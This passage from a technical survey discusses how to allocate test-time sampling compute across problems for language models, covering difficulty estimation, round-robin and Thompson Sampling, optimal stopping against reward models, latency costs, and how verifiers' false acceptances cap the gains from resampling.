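These figures are weaker evidence than the win rates. On another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen model with the ArmoRM reward model had a median win rate of 0.49, slightly worse than uniform allocation with the same budget, yet its median on the second measure was still 152. Luck explains part of this, because for a single prompt the best of 120 samples beats the best of 150 new ones 44% of the time. The win rates suggest that the method has a real but modest advantage over uniform allocation.

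Both measures are based on reward, so neither shows whether the chosen answers were more correct or more useful to people. A method that is more efficient at finding high-scoring answers will also be more efficient at finding answers that the reward model overrates.

#### Why variance alone is a poor guide

Raman and colleagues also tried a simpler rule. After the same 90 samples per prompt, it divides the remaining samples in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. The rule did about as well as uniform allocation, with median win rates of 0.48 to 0.50.

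The result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that prompts with more variable scores should get more samples, or Damani and colleagues' finding of larger savings on prompts with extreme variance. A large standard deviation can come from unusually bad answers, and it doesn't reflect how high the best score already is. After 90 samples, a prompt may have produced an exceptional answer that another 30 are unlikely to beat. The full method accounts for both problems because it estimates the expected improvement over the current best.

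The weak results for Qwen with ArmoRM fit this explanation, since most of its prompts had a long tail of low scores.

### Why small pilots fail on hard problems

A pilot of 90 samples provides a lot of information when each sample has a score, but it can provide much less when answers are either right or wrong and the problem is hard. A problem with a 1% pass rate fails 16 times in a row 85% of the time. After 16 failures, a developer can't tell it apart from an impossible problem, even though enough attempts would almost certainly solve it.

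A larger pilot would separate them, but it would use up the attempts it was supposed to save. At a 1% pass rate, a developer needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. With a verifier that recognises correct answers, the first success also solves the problem, so finding out whether a hard problem is solvable takes about as much work as solving it.

Sampling from a smaller model is cheaper, and Bae tested whether this helps. A smaller model first attempted each MATH problem several times, and its results guided the attempts of Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-6.9B, two weak models. The cost of the small model's samples came out of the same budget, which averaged 16 attempts per problem. The comparison was with simply trying each unsolved problem in turn. The table gives the change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points:

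| Trial samples per problem | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 8 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 16 | −3.7 | −2.6 |
| 32 | −7.9 | −3.4 |

Every pilot worsened the result, and larger pilots worsened it more. The smaller model also failed almost every time on hard problems, so its samples were little help in predicting which of those problems the larger model could solve.

A difficulty estimate is much more attractive when it is already available, for example from earlier runs on the same problems. Otherwise, comparisons between allocation methods should include the compute used to produce it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* leaves out the 2,048 samples per question it uses to estimate difficulty. Damani and colleagues leave out the compute for their training set, though this could be spread across many later problems. Raman and colleagues include all the compute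 used for estimation, and their gains over uniform allocation are modest.

### Testing the rules with known pass rates

Even free and perfect difficulty estimates don't help if the rule that uses them to allocate attempts is wrong. Bae tested this by applying several published rules to the true pass rates and comparing the resulting allocations with uniform allocation and the best possible allocation.

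The experiment used only existing data, most of it from Brown and colleagues' stored attempts and the rest from two other public collections. Bae took each problem's share of correct attempts as its pass rate and used that to calculate the chance of solving the problem with any number of attempts. Every allocation used an average of 16 attempts per problem and gave each problem at least one. Each problem's number of attempts was fixed in advance, so sampling could not stop early after a success.

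The rules all give harder problems more attempts:

- The calibration rule, which a 2025 paper by Park and colleagues introduced, asks how many attempts a problem needs for a high chance of success. Bae set this chance at 95%. The answer is log(0.05)/log(1 − p), rounded up, subject to a cap that keeps the total within budget. Without the cap, a problem would get 5 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 29 at 10% and 299 at 1%.
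- A second rule gives attempts in proportion to 1 − p.
- A third rule sorts problems into three equal groups by pass rate and gives them attempts in the ratio 21:30:45. With an average of 16, that is 10.5 for the easiest group, 15 for the middle one and 22.5 for the hardest.

A fourth rule, which allocated attempts in proportion to e^(−p), did worse than the calibration rule on the easier workloads and gained at most 6% of the headroom on the hard ones.

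The table shows five of the ten workloads Bae reports. Headroom is in percentage points of coverage, and the last three columns give the share of headroom each rule captured. A negative share means the rule did worse than uniform allocation.

| Workload | Mean pass rate | Budget × pass rate | Headroom | Calibration rule | Proportional to 1 − p | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0% | −1% | −34% |
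| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 6% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Grade-school math, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 93% | 71% | 28% |

The calibration rule was the best published rule on nearly every workload. It captured between half and all of the headroom on the five easier workloads, but at most 13% on the five harder ones. On programming-contest problems with Llama-3-70B, where the mean pass rate was 7.4%, it captured 2% of the 6-point headroom.

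Capturing a high share of the headroom doesn't always mean a large gain. On grade-school math, the calibration rule captured 93% of it but solved only about 1.8% more of the problems, because uniform allocation was already close to the best possible. The rule's largest gain in the table is about 5.6 points, on MATH with Llama-3-70B. In the hardest row, it gained nothing, although the best allocation would have solved an additional 8.4% of the problems.

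#### Why the rules fail on hard workloads

When most problems have very low pass rates, the calibration rule would give nearly all of them more attempts than the budget allows. Most therefore reach the cap and get the same number, so the allocation is almost uniform. For instance, in the five-problem example with 20 attempts, the rule gives two to the easiest problem and an average of 4.5 to the other four, including the one with a pass rate of 0.002. It captures roughly a quarter of the headroom.

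Allocating in proportion to 1 − p is nearly uniform on these workloads too. Dividing the problems into three groups is worse than uniform allocation because, on a hard workload, the easiest third contains most of the problems that the model can solve at all, and this rule takes away about a third of their attempts. With Pythia-6.9B on MATH, it solved about 3 percentage points fewer problems than uniform allocation.

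The column for budget times pass rate gives the average number of correct answers per problem under uniform allocation. The calibration rule captured at least half of the headroom on every workload where this average was 4 or more, and at most 13% on every workload where it was 1.5 or less. None of the ten workloads fell in between. A high average usually means that most problems are above the peak of the inverted U, and a low one that many are below it.

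This number is easy to calculate from an approximate pass rate, but it is an average and can hide a group of impossible problems. Bae also counted the share of problems below the peak, which should detect such a group. But across eleven combinations of model and workload, the mean pass rate predicted the captured share at least as well, with a rank correlation of 0.98 compared with −0.92 for the share below the peak. Several combinations use the same problems, so they provide fewer than eleven independent tests.

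#### With estimated pass rates

Bae then replaced the true pass rates with estimates from a similar model's past results on the same problems. With these estimates, the greedy rule based on marginal value beat uniform allocation by 3.3 to 6.6 points on MATH with the two Pythia models, and by 2.6 points on contest problems with Llama-3-8B. With Llama-3-70B on contest problems, it ranged from 1.1 points worse than uniform allocation to 0.1 points better. The calibration rule and the 1 − p rule gained almost nothing with the same estimates, and the three-group rule lost up to 3.1 points.

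Every rule gained about 0.7 points when it used only the official MATH difficulty levels, which people assigned. These rough labels may take no compute to obtain, but they don't identify the particular problems that a weak model has a chance of solving. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* likewise found that levels based on the policy's own results predicted the effect of extra compute better than the official ones.

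### When harder problems should get more

The published methods may still have suited the settings in which researchers tested them, despite the failures on hard workloads. Bae could estimate the budget times the pass rate for eight of the 13 surveyed papers whose rules give the most attempts to the hardest problems. In five of the eight, this product was about 4 to 17 in the easier settings, a range where such rules were close to optimal in the replay.

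Among the nine of these papers with usable figures, the median accuracy on a single attempt was about 36%, so the benchmarks were not mainly easy ones. The budgets were large enough to make up for the low accuracy. When Park and colleagues tested the calibration rule on 500 MATH problems, the six models had pass rates between 23% and 80% and averaged 15 to 41 attempts per problem. Multiplying each model's pass rate by its average number of attempts gives between 9 and 15, so it was sensible to give harder problems more attempts.

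Park and colleagues chose to give the hardest problems the maximum budget, describing this as "erring on the side of optimism". This is reasonable if the developer doesn't trust the difficulty estimates, because a rule for giving up on problems can abandon some that are solvable. Giving the hardest problems the maximum budget wastes little compute when few problems are impossible. It wastes much more when many are impossible at the available budget, as in the code experiment by Damani and colleagues, where half of the problems had an estimated pass rate of zero.

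Some of the published settings are in that range. With the smallest model on AIME, a difficult math competition, the calibration rule's product was 0.3. Many of the harder settings in the other papers fall between 1.5 and 4, where the replay has no data. Bae also leaves open whether the strongest current models would show gains of the same size, since the stored samples come mostly from small and older models. A stronger model has higher pass rates on a given benchmark, which favours giving harder problems more attempts, but testing it on harder problems can lower the product again.

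## Adjusting the allocation as results come in

A developer who checks each attempt before making the next can drop a problem after its first success and use the freed attempts on other problems. This requires a verifier that can confirm success, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The simplest method is round-robin, which gives each unsolved problem one attempt in turn until the budget runs out.

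In the five-problem example with 20 attempts, uniform allocation solves 2.72 problems on average, round-robin solves about 3.0, and the best fixed plan, which requires knowing every pass rate, solves 3.02. Stopping at the first success therefore helps about as much in this example as knowing the pass rates. Round-robin is also the baseline for more complex sequential rules, since a rule can beat uniform allocation just by stopping after a success.

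A developer who knows the pass rates and sees each result before the next attempt can do better than with only one of these. The best policy is to keep trying the unsolved problem with the highest pass rate until an attempt succeeds, and then move to the next highest. In the example, this solves about 3.4 problems. The inverted U disappears because attempts on an easy problem stop as soon as one succeeds. Round-robin solves 3.0 problems, so information about the problems can add up to about 0.4.

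### Why round-robin is hard to beat without more information

Suppose half the problems in a batch have a pass rate of 50%, the other half have a pass rate of 1%, and the developer can't tell which are which. Before any attempts, every problem has an expected pass rate of 25.5%. A failure is more likely on a hard problem, so the estimate drops to 17% after one failure, 7% after three and 2.6% after five. In general, the expected pass rate after k failures is

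E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k],

where E is an average over the prior, meaning what the developer believes about a problem's pass rate before spending the budget. This value never rises as k grows. If every problem starts with the same prior, the best candidate for the next attempt is always the unsolved problem with the fewest failures, and choosing it every time amounts to taking the problems in turn.

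Looking further ahead doesn't help either. Bae explains this with the theory of bandit problems, which deals with repeated choices among options with uncertain rewards. In many such problems, it makes sense to try an option that looks poor, because it may turn out to be good and can then be chosen many times. Here, only a success can make a problem look more promising, and a success ends the work on it. An unsolved problem can therefore only look worse after more attempts, so it is optimal to pick whichever problem looks best now.

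The argument assumes that attempts are independent and use the same amount of compute, and that the verifier uses no compute and makes no mistakes. It doesn't cover an agent that reads the error message from a failed run and tries again, since the agent's chance of success changes between attempts. If attempts at a problem tend to fail together, the developer learns less from each failure than the formula implies.

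### How much stopping early gains by itself

*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats allocation as a multi-armed bandit, where each problem is an option and each attempt chooses that option once. Its basic method, Elimination, generates one new answer per round for every active problem and drops a problem once one of its answers scores above a threshold. With a perfect verifier, this is the same as round-robin over the unsolved problems.

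They compared it with uniform allocation and with a two-stage method that spends part of the budget estimating difficulty. With an answer key as the verifier, its largest gain in coverage over uniform allocation on 500 MATH problems was 11.1 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B with an average of eight attempts per problem. This gain comes from stopping after a success and doesn't depend on estimating difficulty.

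They also tried an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each problem's average score and attempts the problem with the highest total. On a set of code problems with exact checking, it behaved identically to Elimination. Every failed attempt scores zero, so all unsolved problems have the same average. The bonus is largest for the problem with the fewest attempts, so the rule becomes round-robin.

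Zuo and Zhu prove that their method needs a budget of about the sum of 1/p over the problems, ignoring logarithmic factors, to solve every problem with high probability. Uniform allocation needs the number of problems times the largest 1/p. For the five-problem example, the two budgets are about 530 and 2,500 attempts. But almost all of the 530 go to the problem with a pass rate of 0.002, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a developer with a smaller budget should give up on that problem.

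Gains were much smaller when a process reward model selected the answers. With 16 attempts per problem, accuracy rose by 2.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Thompson Sampling with past runs

Round-robin is optimal only when nothing distinguishes the problems. Bae tested what happens when a developer has a record of how often a related model solved each one. The main policy was Thompson Sampling, a method from 1933 that keeps a probability distribution over each problem's pass rate and repeats three steps:

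1. It draws a random pass rate from the distribution for each unsolved problem.
2. It attempts the problem with the highest draw.
3. If the attempt fails, it multiplies the weight of each possible pass rate p by 1 − p and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Compute usually goes to problems that look promising, but the number drawn for a problem with an uncertain pass rate is sometimes high enough for that problem to be tried. Repeated failures make high draws rarer, so the policy gradually allocates less compute to that problem.

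Bae sorted the problems into five groups by the related model's pass rate. Each problem's prior was the distribution of the target model's pass rates on calibration problems from the same group, so a problem's own results never influenced its prior. The comparison used the same prior for every problem.

The table shows a selection of the results. The last two columns give the change from round-robin in percentage points.

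| Workload | Attempts per problem | Solved by round-robin | Thompson Sampling, same prior for all | Thompson Sampling, past runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 4.8% | −0.4 | +7.9 |
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 14.1% | −0.2 | +12.5 |
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 64 | 34.7% | −0.1 | +12.3 |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.5% | −0.1 | +4.0 |
| Formal proofs, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 40.0% | +0.2 | +2.1 |
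| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 4 | 53.4% | 0.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 78.2% | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 64 | 90.3% | 0.0 | −0.6 |

With past runs from the larger Pythia-6.9B, Thompson Sampling raised the share of problems Pythia-1.4B solved from about 14% to 27%. The gain is large because Pythia-1.4B never solved 64% of these problems in the stored samples, and round-robin spends at least 64% of its attempts on them. Thompson Sampling can use the past runs to decide which problems to leave until last.

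Without past runs, no policy beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points in any of the 18 combinations of workload and budget. Bae also tested a UCB rule and a rule that always attempts the problem with the highest expected pass rate. With past runs, both came close to Thompson Sampling on the hardest workloads, so having past runs mattered much more than the choice of policy. A rule from the survey samples until success but allows harder problems more attempts. It never beat round-robin and lost 4.4 points on formal proofs.

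The gain remained after accounting for the length of each attempt. Correct answers from Pythia-1.4B averaged about 350 characters and wrong ones about 610, so favouring solvable problems also reduced the amount of text generated.

Bae doesn't count the past runs against the budget, because they have already happened. This is reasonable for a benchmark that a company reruns on every version of a model, or for reinforcement learning, which reuses the same training problems. The method doesn't help with a new question from a user, which has no past runs. The records in the main experiment were also unusually detailed, since most came from collections with 10,000 attempts per problem. Like a small pilot, a record of only a few attempts can't distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones.

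### How informative the prior must be

Bae measured the quality of a prior by its rank correlation with the true pass rates, which is 1 if the two put the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. To lower this correlation without changing anything else, Bae added noise to the past runs. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B and 16 attempts per problem, Thompson Sampling gained 12.2 points at a correlation of 0.93, 4.2 at 0.67 and 0.6 at 0.42, but lost 0.8 at 0.29.

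Thompson Sampling broke even at a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 on the workloads in this test. On MATH with Gemma-2B, the rule that picks the highest expected pass rate needed about 0.55. Most of the cheaper sources of information fell near or below these levels:

| Source of the prior | Rank correlation with true pass rates | Change from round-robin, points |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of the problem's wording | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0 or less |
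| Features and ratings from small language models | 0.10 to 0.46 | −2.1 to −0.1 |
| Difficulty judgements by Gemini and Claude | 0.36 to 0.40 for Pythia, 0.58 for Gemma-2B | −0.1 to +1.7 |
| Past runs of a dissimilar model | 0.42 | −1.1 |
| Past runs of a related model | 0.69 to 0.93 | +3.4 to +13.7 |

These results are for 16 attempts per problem. In the experiment with small pilots, fresh samples from a smaller model, which counted against the budget, also did worse than round-robin.

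The difficulty judgements failed because they were most accurate for Llama-3-70B, the model with the least to gain on MATH. Gemini and Claude largely agreed with each other (rank correlation 0.89), and their judgements tracked Llama-3-70B's pass rates fairly well (0.77 to 0.81). They were much worse at predicting which problems Pythia would fail. Showing the rater 20 problems that Pythia-1.4B had solved or failed raised the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.40. Bae's results don't show whether the judgements would help a strong model on problems that are hard for it.

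Past runs from the same model family aren't always good enough either. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Bae kept only the 414 questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's pass rates on these had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the smaller model's, and Thompson Sampling lost 2.7 points even with a perfect verifier. Before relying on past runs, a developer can measure the correlation on a calibration set and use round-robin if it is low.

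Failed answers may also contain information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out. Zuo and Zhu tested a rule that favours problems on which the policy gives more varied answers. On 56 MATH problems that a small Llama model hadn't solved in 16 attempts, the rule did better than Elimination. On the unsolvable problems, the policy often gave incomplete or badly formatted answers, which the rule counted as low variety. The rule requires no extra attempts or history, but the test was small and the researchers chose the cap on attempts per problem that gave the best result.

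#### Losses on easy work

Bae repeated the experiment with new samples from Qwen2.5 models on 200 of the harder MATH problems. With 4 attempts per problem, the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 36% under round-robin allocation, and using past runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter math model raised that by 2.4 points. With 16 attempts per problem, there was no gain.

The same problems were much easier for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and round-robin solved 91% of them with 16 attempts each. Using past runs from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered that share by 4.2 points with Thompson Sampling and by 10.9 with the UCB rule. The rank correlation was 0.77, far above the break-even level on the hard workloads, so a high correlation does not guarantee a gain. When round-robin already solves nearly everything, the remaining gains come from a few hard problems, and an imperfect prior takes attempts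 away from them.

Tempering the prior limits the losses. A tempered prior mixes the distribution based on past runs with the one shared by all problems, so another model's failures alone can't make a problem look hopeless. When Bae chose the mixing weight using calibration problems, the loss with 16 attempts disappeared, but the gain for the smaller model with 4 attempts fell from 2.9 to 1.6 points in that test. A fixed weight of 75% on past runs kept a gain of 2.4 points and avoided the losses, but Bae picked it after seeing the results.

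### When to stop if there is no pass mark

A reward model scores answers rather than passing or failing them, so it is never certain that an answer is good enough to stop. Economists study the decision of when to stop as the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. The player pays a fee to open each box, which contains an unknown prize, and keeps the best prize found. For a language model, opening a box means generating and scoring one more answer.

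If all the boxes are alike, the best rule is to calculate a threshold τ from

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where v is the score of a new answer and c is the cost of generating it, in the same units. The left side is the expected improvement from another answer when the best score so far is τ. The player stops as soon as the best score reaches τ, because from then on the expected improvement no longer covers the cost.

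#### Why this can save almost half the samples

The saving is easiest to calculate with ranks instead of raw scores. An answer's rank is the share of the policy's possible answers to the same prompt that score lower, so ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the best rank so far is u, a new answer beats it with probability 1 − u, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − u)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − u)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives a threshold of 1 − √(2c).

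The first answer ranked above a threshold t is equally likely to have any rank between t and 1, so its average rank is 1 − (1 − t)/2. Finding it takes n = 1/(1 − t) samples on average, so its average rank is also 1 − 1/(2n). The answer chosen by best-of-N has an average rank of 1 − 1/(N + 1). These average ranks are equal when n = (N + 1)/2, so the stopping rule matches best-of-N while taking, on average, a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2N) fewer samples.

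*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses this result as an upper limit on how much sampling an adaptive method can save. For N = 40, stopping at the first answer with a rank above about 0.95 takes 20.5 samples on average, 48.75% fewer than the full 40.

All of this saving comes from luck in the answers sampled for each prompt. Differences in difficulty between prompts contribute nothing, because all prompts are the same on the rank scale. Best-of-40 always samples 40 answers, even if the third is excellent or all 40 are mediocre. The stopping rule stops after the third answer in the first case and keeps sampling in the second.

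#### Learning the threshold while sampling

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the distribution of scores for each prompt. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimate this distribution during sampling in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. After a minimum number of answers, their method fits a curve to the scores above the median and uses it to calculate a threshold, which it sets somewhat high while there is little data. Sampling stops when the best score so far passes the threshold.

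Raw scores vary widely between prompts, so a fixed cost per sample would mean different things on different prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare each score v with κ, an estimate of the prompt's 99th percentile, and convert it to an "acceptance rate":

min(2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1).

An answer at or above κ counts as 1, and an answer one point below it counts as 0.54.

The tests covered 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, with 960 stored answers for each combination. The method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than drawing a fixed number to reach the same average acceptance rate, with larger savings at stricter targets. When both approaches used the same number of samples, the method found the higher-scoring answer more than 54% of the time in most cost settings, counting a tie as half a win. The tests measured only reward, not whether the answers were correct.

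#### Asking the policy whether it can do better

In an earlier method, the policy makes this judgement itself. Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer, after each response, whether it would do better if it started over. The training data came from pairs of its own responses scored by a reward model. The correct reply was "No" if a response scored at least as high as the other one in its pair. The probability of "No" therefore estimates the chance that a new sample would be no better, which is close to the rank in the calculation above.

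On grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 84.2% with one sample to 91.0% with 16. Stopping once the probability of "No" passed 0.98 gave 90.8% with an average of 3.7 samples. A threshold of 0.92 gave 89.2%, about 74% of the full improvement, with an average of 1.2 samples. Some of that gain may come from always choosing the most likely next word in the first answer, and not from the decision to stop.

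Manvi and colleagues also tried using the original reward model's raw score to decide when to stop sampling. This did little better than choosing at random which problems got more samples, even though the same model ranked finished answers very well. A score can be useful for comparing answers without indicating whether the policy could produce a better one.

### What waiting costs

Best-of-40 can generate all 40 answers at once. The one-at-a-time rule that matches it generates an average of 20.5 answers, one after another, so it takes roughly 20 times as long if the server has room for the whole batch. For about one prompt in 20, it needs more than 60 answers.

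Round-robin over a large batch of problems suffers less from this, because all the attempts in a round can run in parallel. Developers can also make several attempts per problem in each round. Zuo and Zhu tried one, two, four and eight, and found that larger rounds improved results less on small budgets but almost as much on large ones. Manvi and colleagues sampled in batches of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so their 3.7 samples took only two batches on average.

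Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches per prompt. They use the best score in the first batch and the time that batch took to decide whether to generate a second and how large to make it. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy, so a lower score is enough to stop.

They tested this in simulations with stored scores from four language models and three reward models. The table shows the reduction in the total of samples and waiting time compared with best-of-40 at the same average rank. Waiting time is converted into samples at the rate in the first column.

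| Cost of one second of waiting | Do larger batches take longer? | Saving, ignoring the measured time | Saving, using the measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Makes no difference | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 samples | No | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 samples | Partly | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| 10 samples | In proportion to size | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| 100 samples | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 samples | Partly | −0.1% | 2.6% |
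| 100 samples | In proportion to size | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Even with no penalty for delay, the two-batch method saved only 10.1%, about a fifth of the theoretical limit. Knowing each prompt's score distribution would have raised the saving to 25%, so much of the shortfall comes from having to estimate that distribution. When delay is penalized and the server can run a whole batch in parallel, the saving almost disappears, and sending all the samples at once is close to optimal.

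The 28.2% saving depends on the simulation's favourable assumptions that waiting times vary widely and that the first batch's time perfectly predicts how busy the server will be for the second. Jacobson and colleagues haven't tested the method on a live server. They expect real servers to fall between the two extremes for batch size, where the saving was 2.6%.

Developers can also save compute without adding rounds by starting all the answers together and abandoning the weak ones early. Manvi and colleagues generated the first 128 tokens (short pieces of text) of each of 16 answers, asked their trained model the same question about each one, and dropped the 12 it rated worst. This cut the text generated per prompt by 56%, while the win rate against GPT-4 on general instructions fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%.

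## How a verifier's false acceptances limit extra sampling

Round-robin and the other methods that stop at the first success treat a problem as solved once the verifier accepts an answer. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, each extra attempt could lead to submitting a wrong answer as well as a right one. On hard problems, such a verifier usually accepts a wrong answer before a right one.

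### The precision ceiling

Suppose a system attempts a problem until the verifier accepts an answer or N attempts run out. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The answer is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = τp.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability f(1 − p).
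- The verifier rejects the answer, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p).

To submit a correct answer on attempt j, the system needs j − 1 rejections followed by a correct answer that the verifier accepts. This has probability (1 − s)^(j−1) × a. Adding these up over N attempts gives the verified success:

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Verified success therefore approaches a/s but can never exceed it, and Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the corresponding error rate, 1 − a/s. A system that retries until the verifier accepts an answer submits a wrong one with probability f(1 − p)/s, after 1/s attempts on average.

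Iyengar proves that the formula also holds when the system makes all N attempts at once and picks at random among the accepted answers. The proof assigns each answer a random arrival time, so that picking at random is equivalent to taking the accepted answer that arrives first. Systems that pick the highest-scoring answer follow a different formula.

The table uses τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, which would be a good verifier by the standards of most learned ones.

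| Pass rate | Average attempts until acceptance | Coverage, 100 attempts | Verified success, 10 attempts | Verified success, 100 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.8 | 99.4% | 30.2% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| 0.005 | 18.4 | 39.4% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The problems that seem to need the most samples have the lowest maximum accuracy. At a pass rate of 0.005, the policy writes a correct answer about once in 200 attempts, but the verifier accepts a wrong answer about once in 20 attempts. After 100 attempts, the system has submitted a wrong answer 91% of the time.

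Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by a gives

1 / (1 + (f/τ) × (1 − p)/p),

so the ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio f/τ. To reach a ceiling of 90% with τ = 0.9, a verifier can accept about one wrong answer in 190 at a pass rate of 0.05, and about one in 2,000 at a pass rate of 0.005.

False acceptances have little noticeable effect when there are few attempts. Iyengar shows that, over N attempts, they lower verified success by at most N × f compared with a verifier that has the same τ and never accepts a wrong answer. If f is 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point. A developer who tests a system with a handful of attempts and then scales up to thousands may therefore not notice the ceiling beforehand.

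Human checks of accepted answers show the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped math problems by how many attempts the policy needed before an answer passed the verifier, then had experts re-examine a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Some rejected answers may have reached the right final answer through flawed reasoning, so the share of wrong final answers could be lower. When two language models judged the same answers, rejection rates also rose with the number of attempts but were much lower, at most 24% in the hardest group.

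The ceiling is also useful for choosing a verifier, because a developer can estimate it without resampling. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested this on all 144 pairings of 12 policies with 12 verifiers, using a single round of checking to estimate how much each policy should gain from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The estimates predicted the actual gains, and were more accurate with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected for an estimate of the long-run result.

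### Strict and lenient verifiers

Published error rates for learned verifiers vary widely. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, cites an LLM verifier with 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on 500 MATH problems, and a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because, as the review notes, the wrong answers used to test the reward model were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

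Taken at face value, they show how the two kinds of error trade off. On a problem with a 5% pass rate, the LLM verifier has a ceiling of 12% and the reward model one of 62%, even though the reward model rejects more than twice as many correct answers. The reward model also needs more attempts, about 20 per acceptance instead of 3. With a single attempt, the LLM verifier does better, submitting the correct answer 4.2% of the time compared with 3.0% for the reward model. The two are about equal at three attempts, and the reward model does better after that.

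Iyengar found this with real coding agents on 492 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified. A language model estimated the probability that each proposed fix was right. With one run per issue, discarding fixes rated below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system discarded good fixes and had no others to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses a threshold from a small labelled sample, used no verifier for one run, a lenient threshold for two runs and a stricter one for four or more.

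### Unit tests with gaps

Much of the interest in this limit goes back to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with their original unit tests as the verifier. It then checked whether programs were really correct using much larger test suites, published after the originals. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that did this but also cut off everything after the decimal point. The function passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

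For each model, they estimated its accuracy with unlimited attempts, which is the precision ceiling averaged over tasks. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling could have made them match it. This result weakened the hope, common in 2024, that cheap models with enough samples could replace expensive ones.

#### When wrong answers carry a cost

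Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as a blank, so by the formula above, extra attempts never lower the score. In real software, a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a reward of 1 for each correct program, a penalty for each accepted wrong program, and 0 for a blank. Even with compute treated as free, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.

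A developer who knew the pass rate would have no reason to set a limit like this. With a penalty of C, an attempt is worth making whenever a/s is above C/(1 + C), and if the first attempt is worth making, so is every later one. For C = 4, the ceiling a/s must be above 80%. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, that requires a pass rate above about 18%, and the best policy on any harder problem is to make no attempts.

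A limit helps because the developer doesn't know the pass rate, and every rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two types of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a pass rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Working through their model gives these probabilities for each attempt, assuming that the tests rejected all earlier ones:

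| Attempt | Task is hard | Tests accept a correct program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the third attempt adds more harm than benefit, so the developer should stop after two. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

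The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. For these slower-rising models, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for accepting a wrong program was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

#### A few bad test suites

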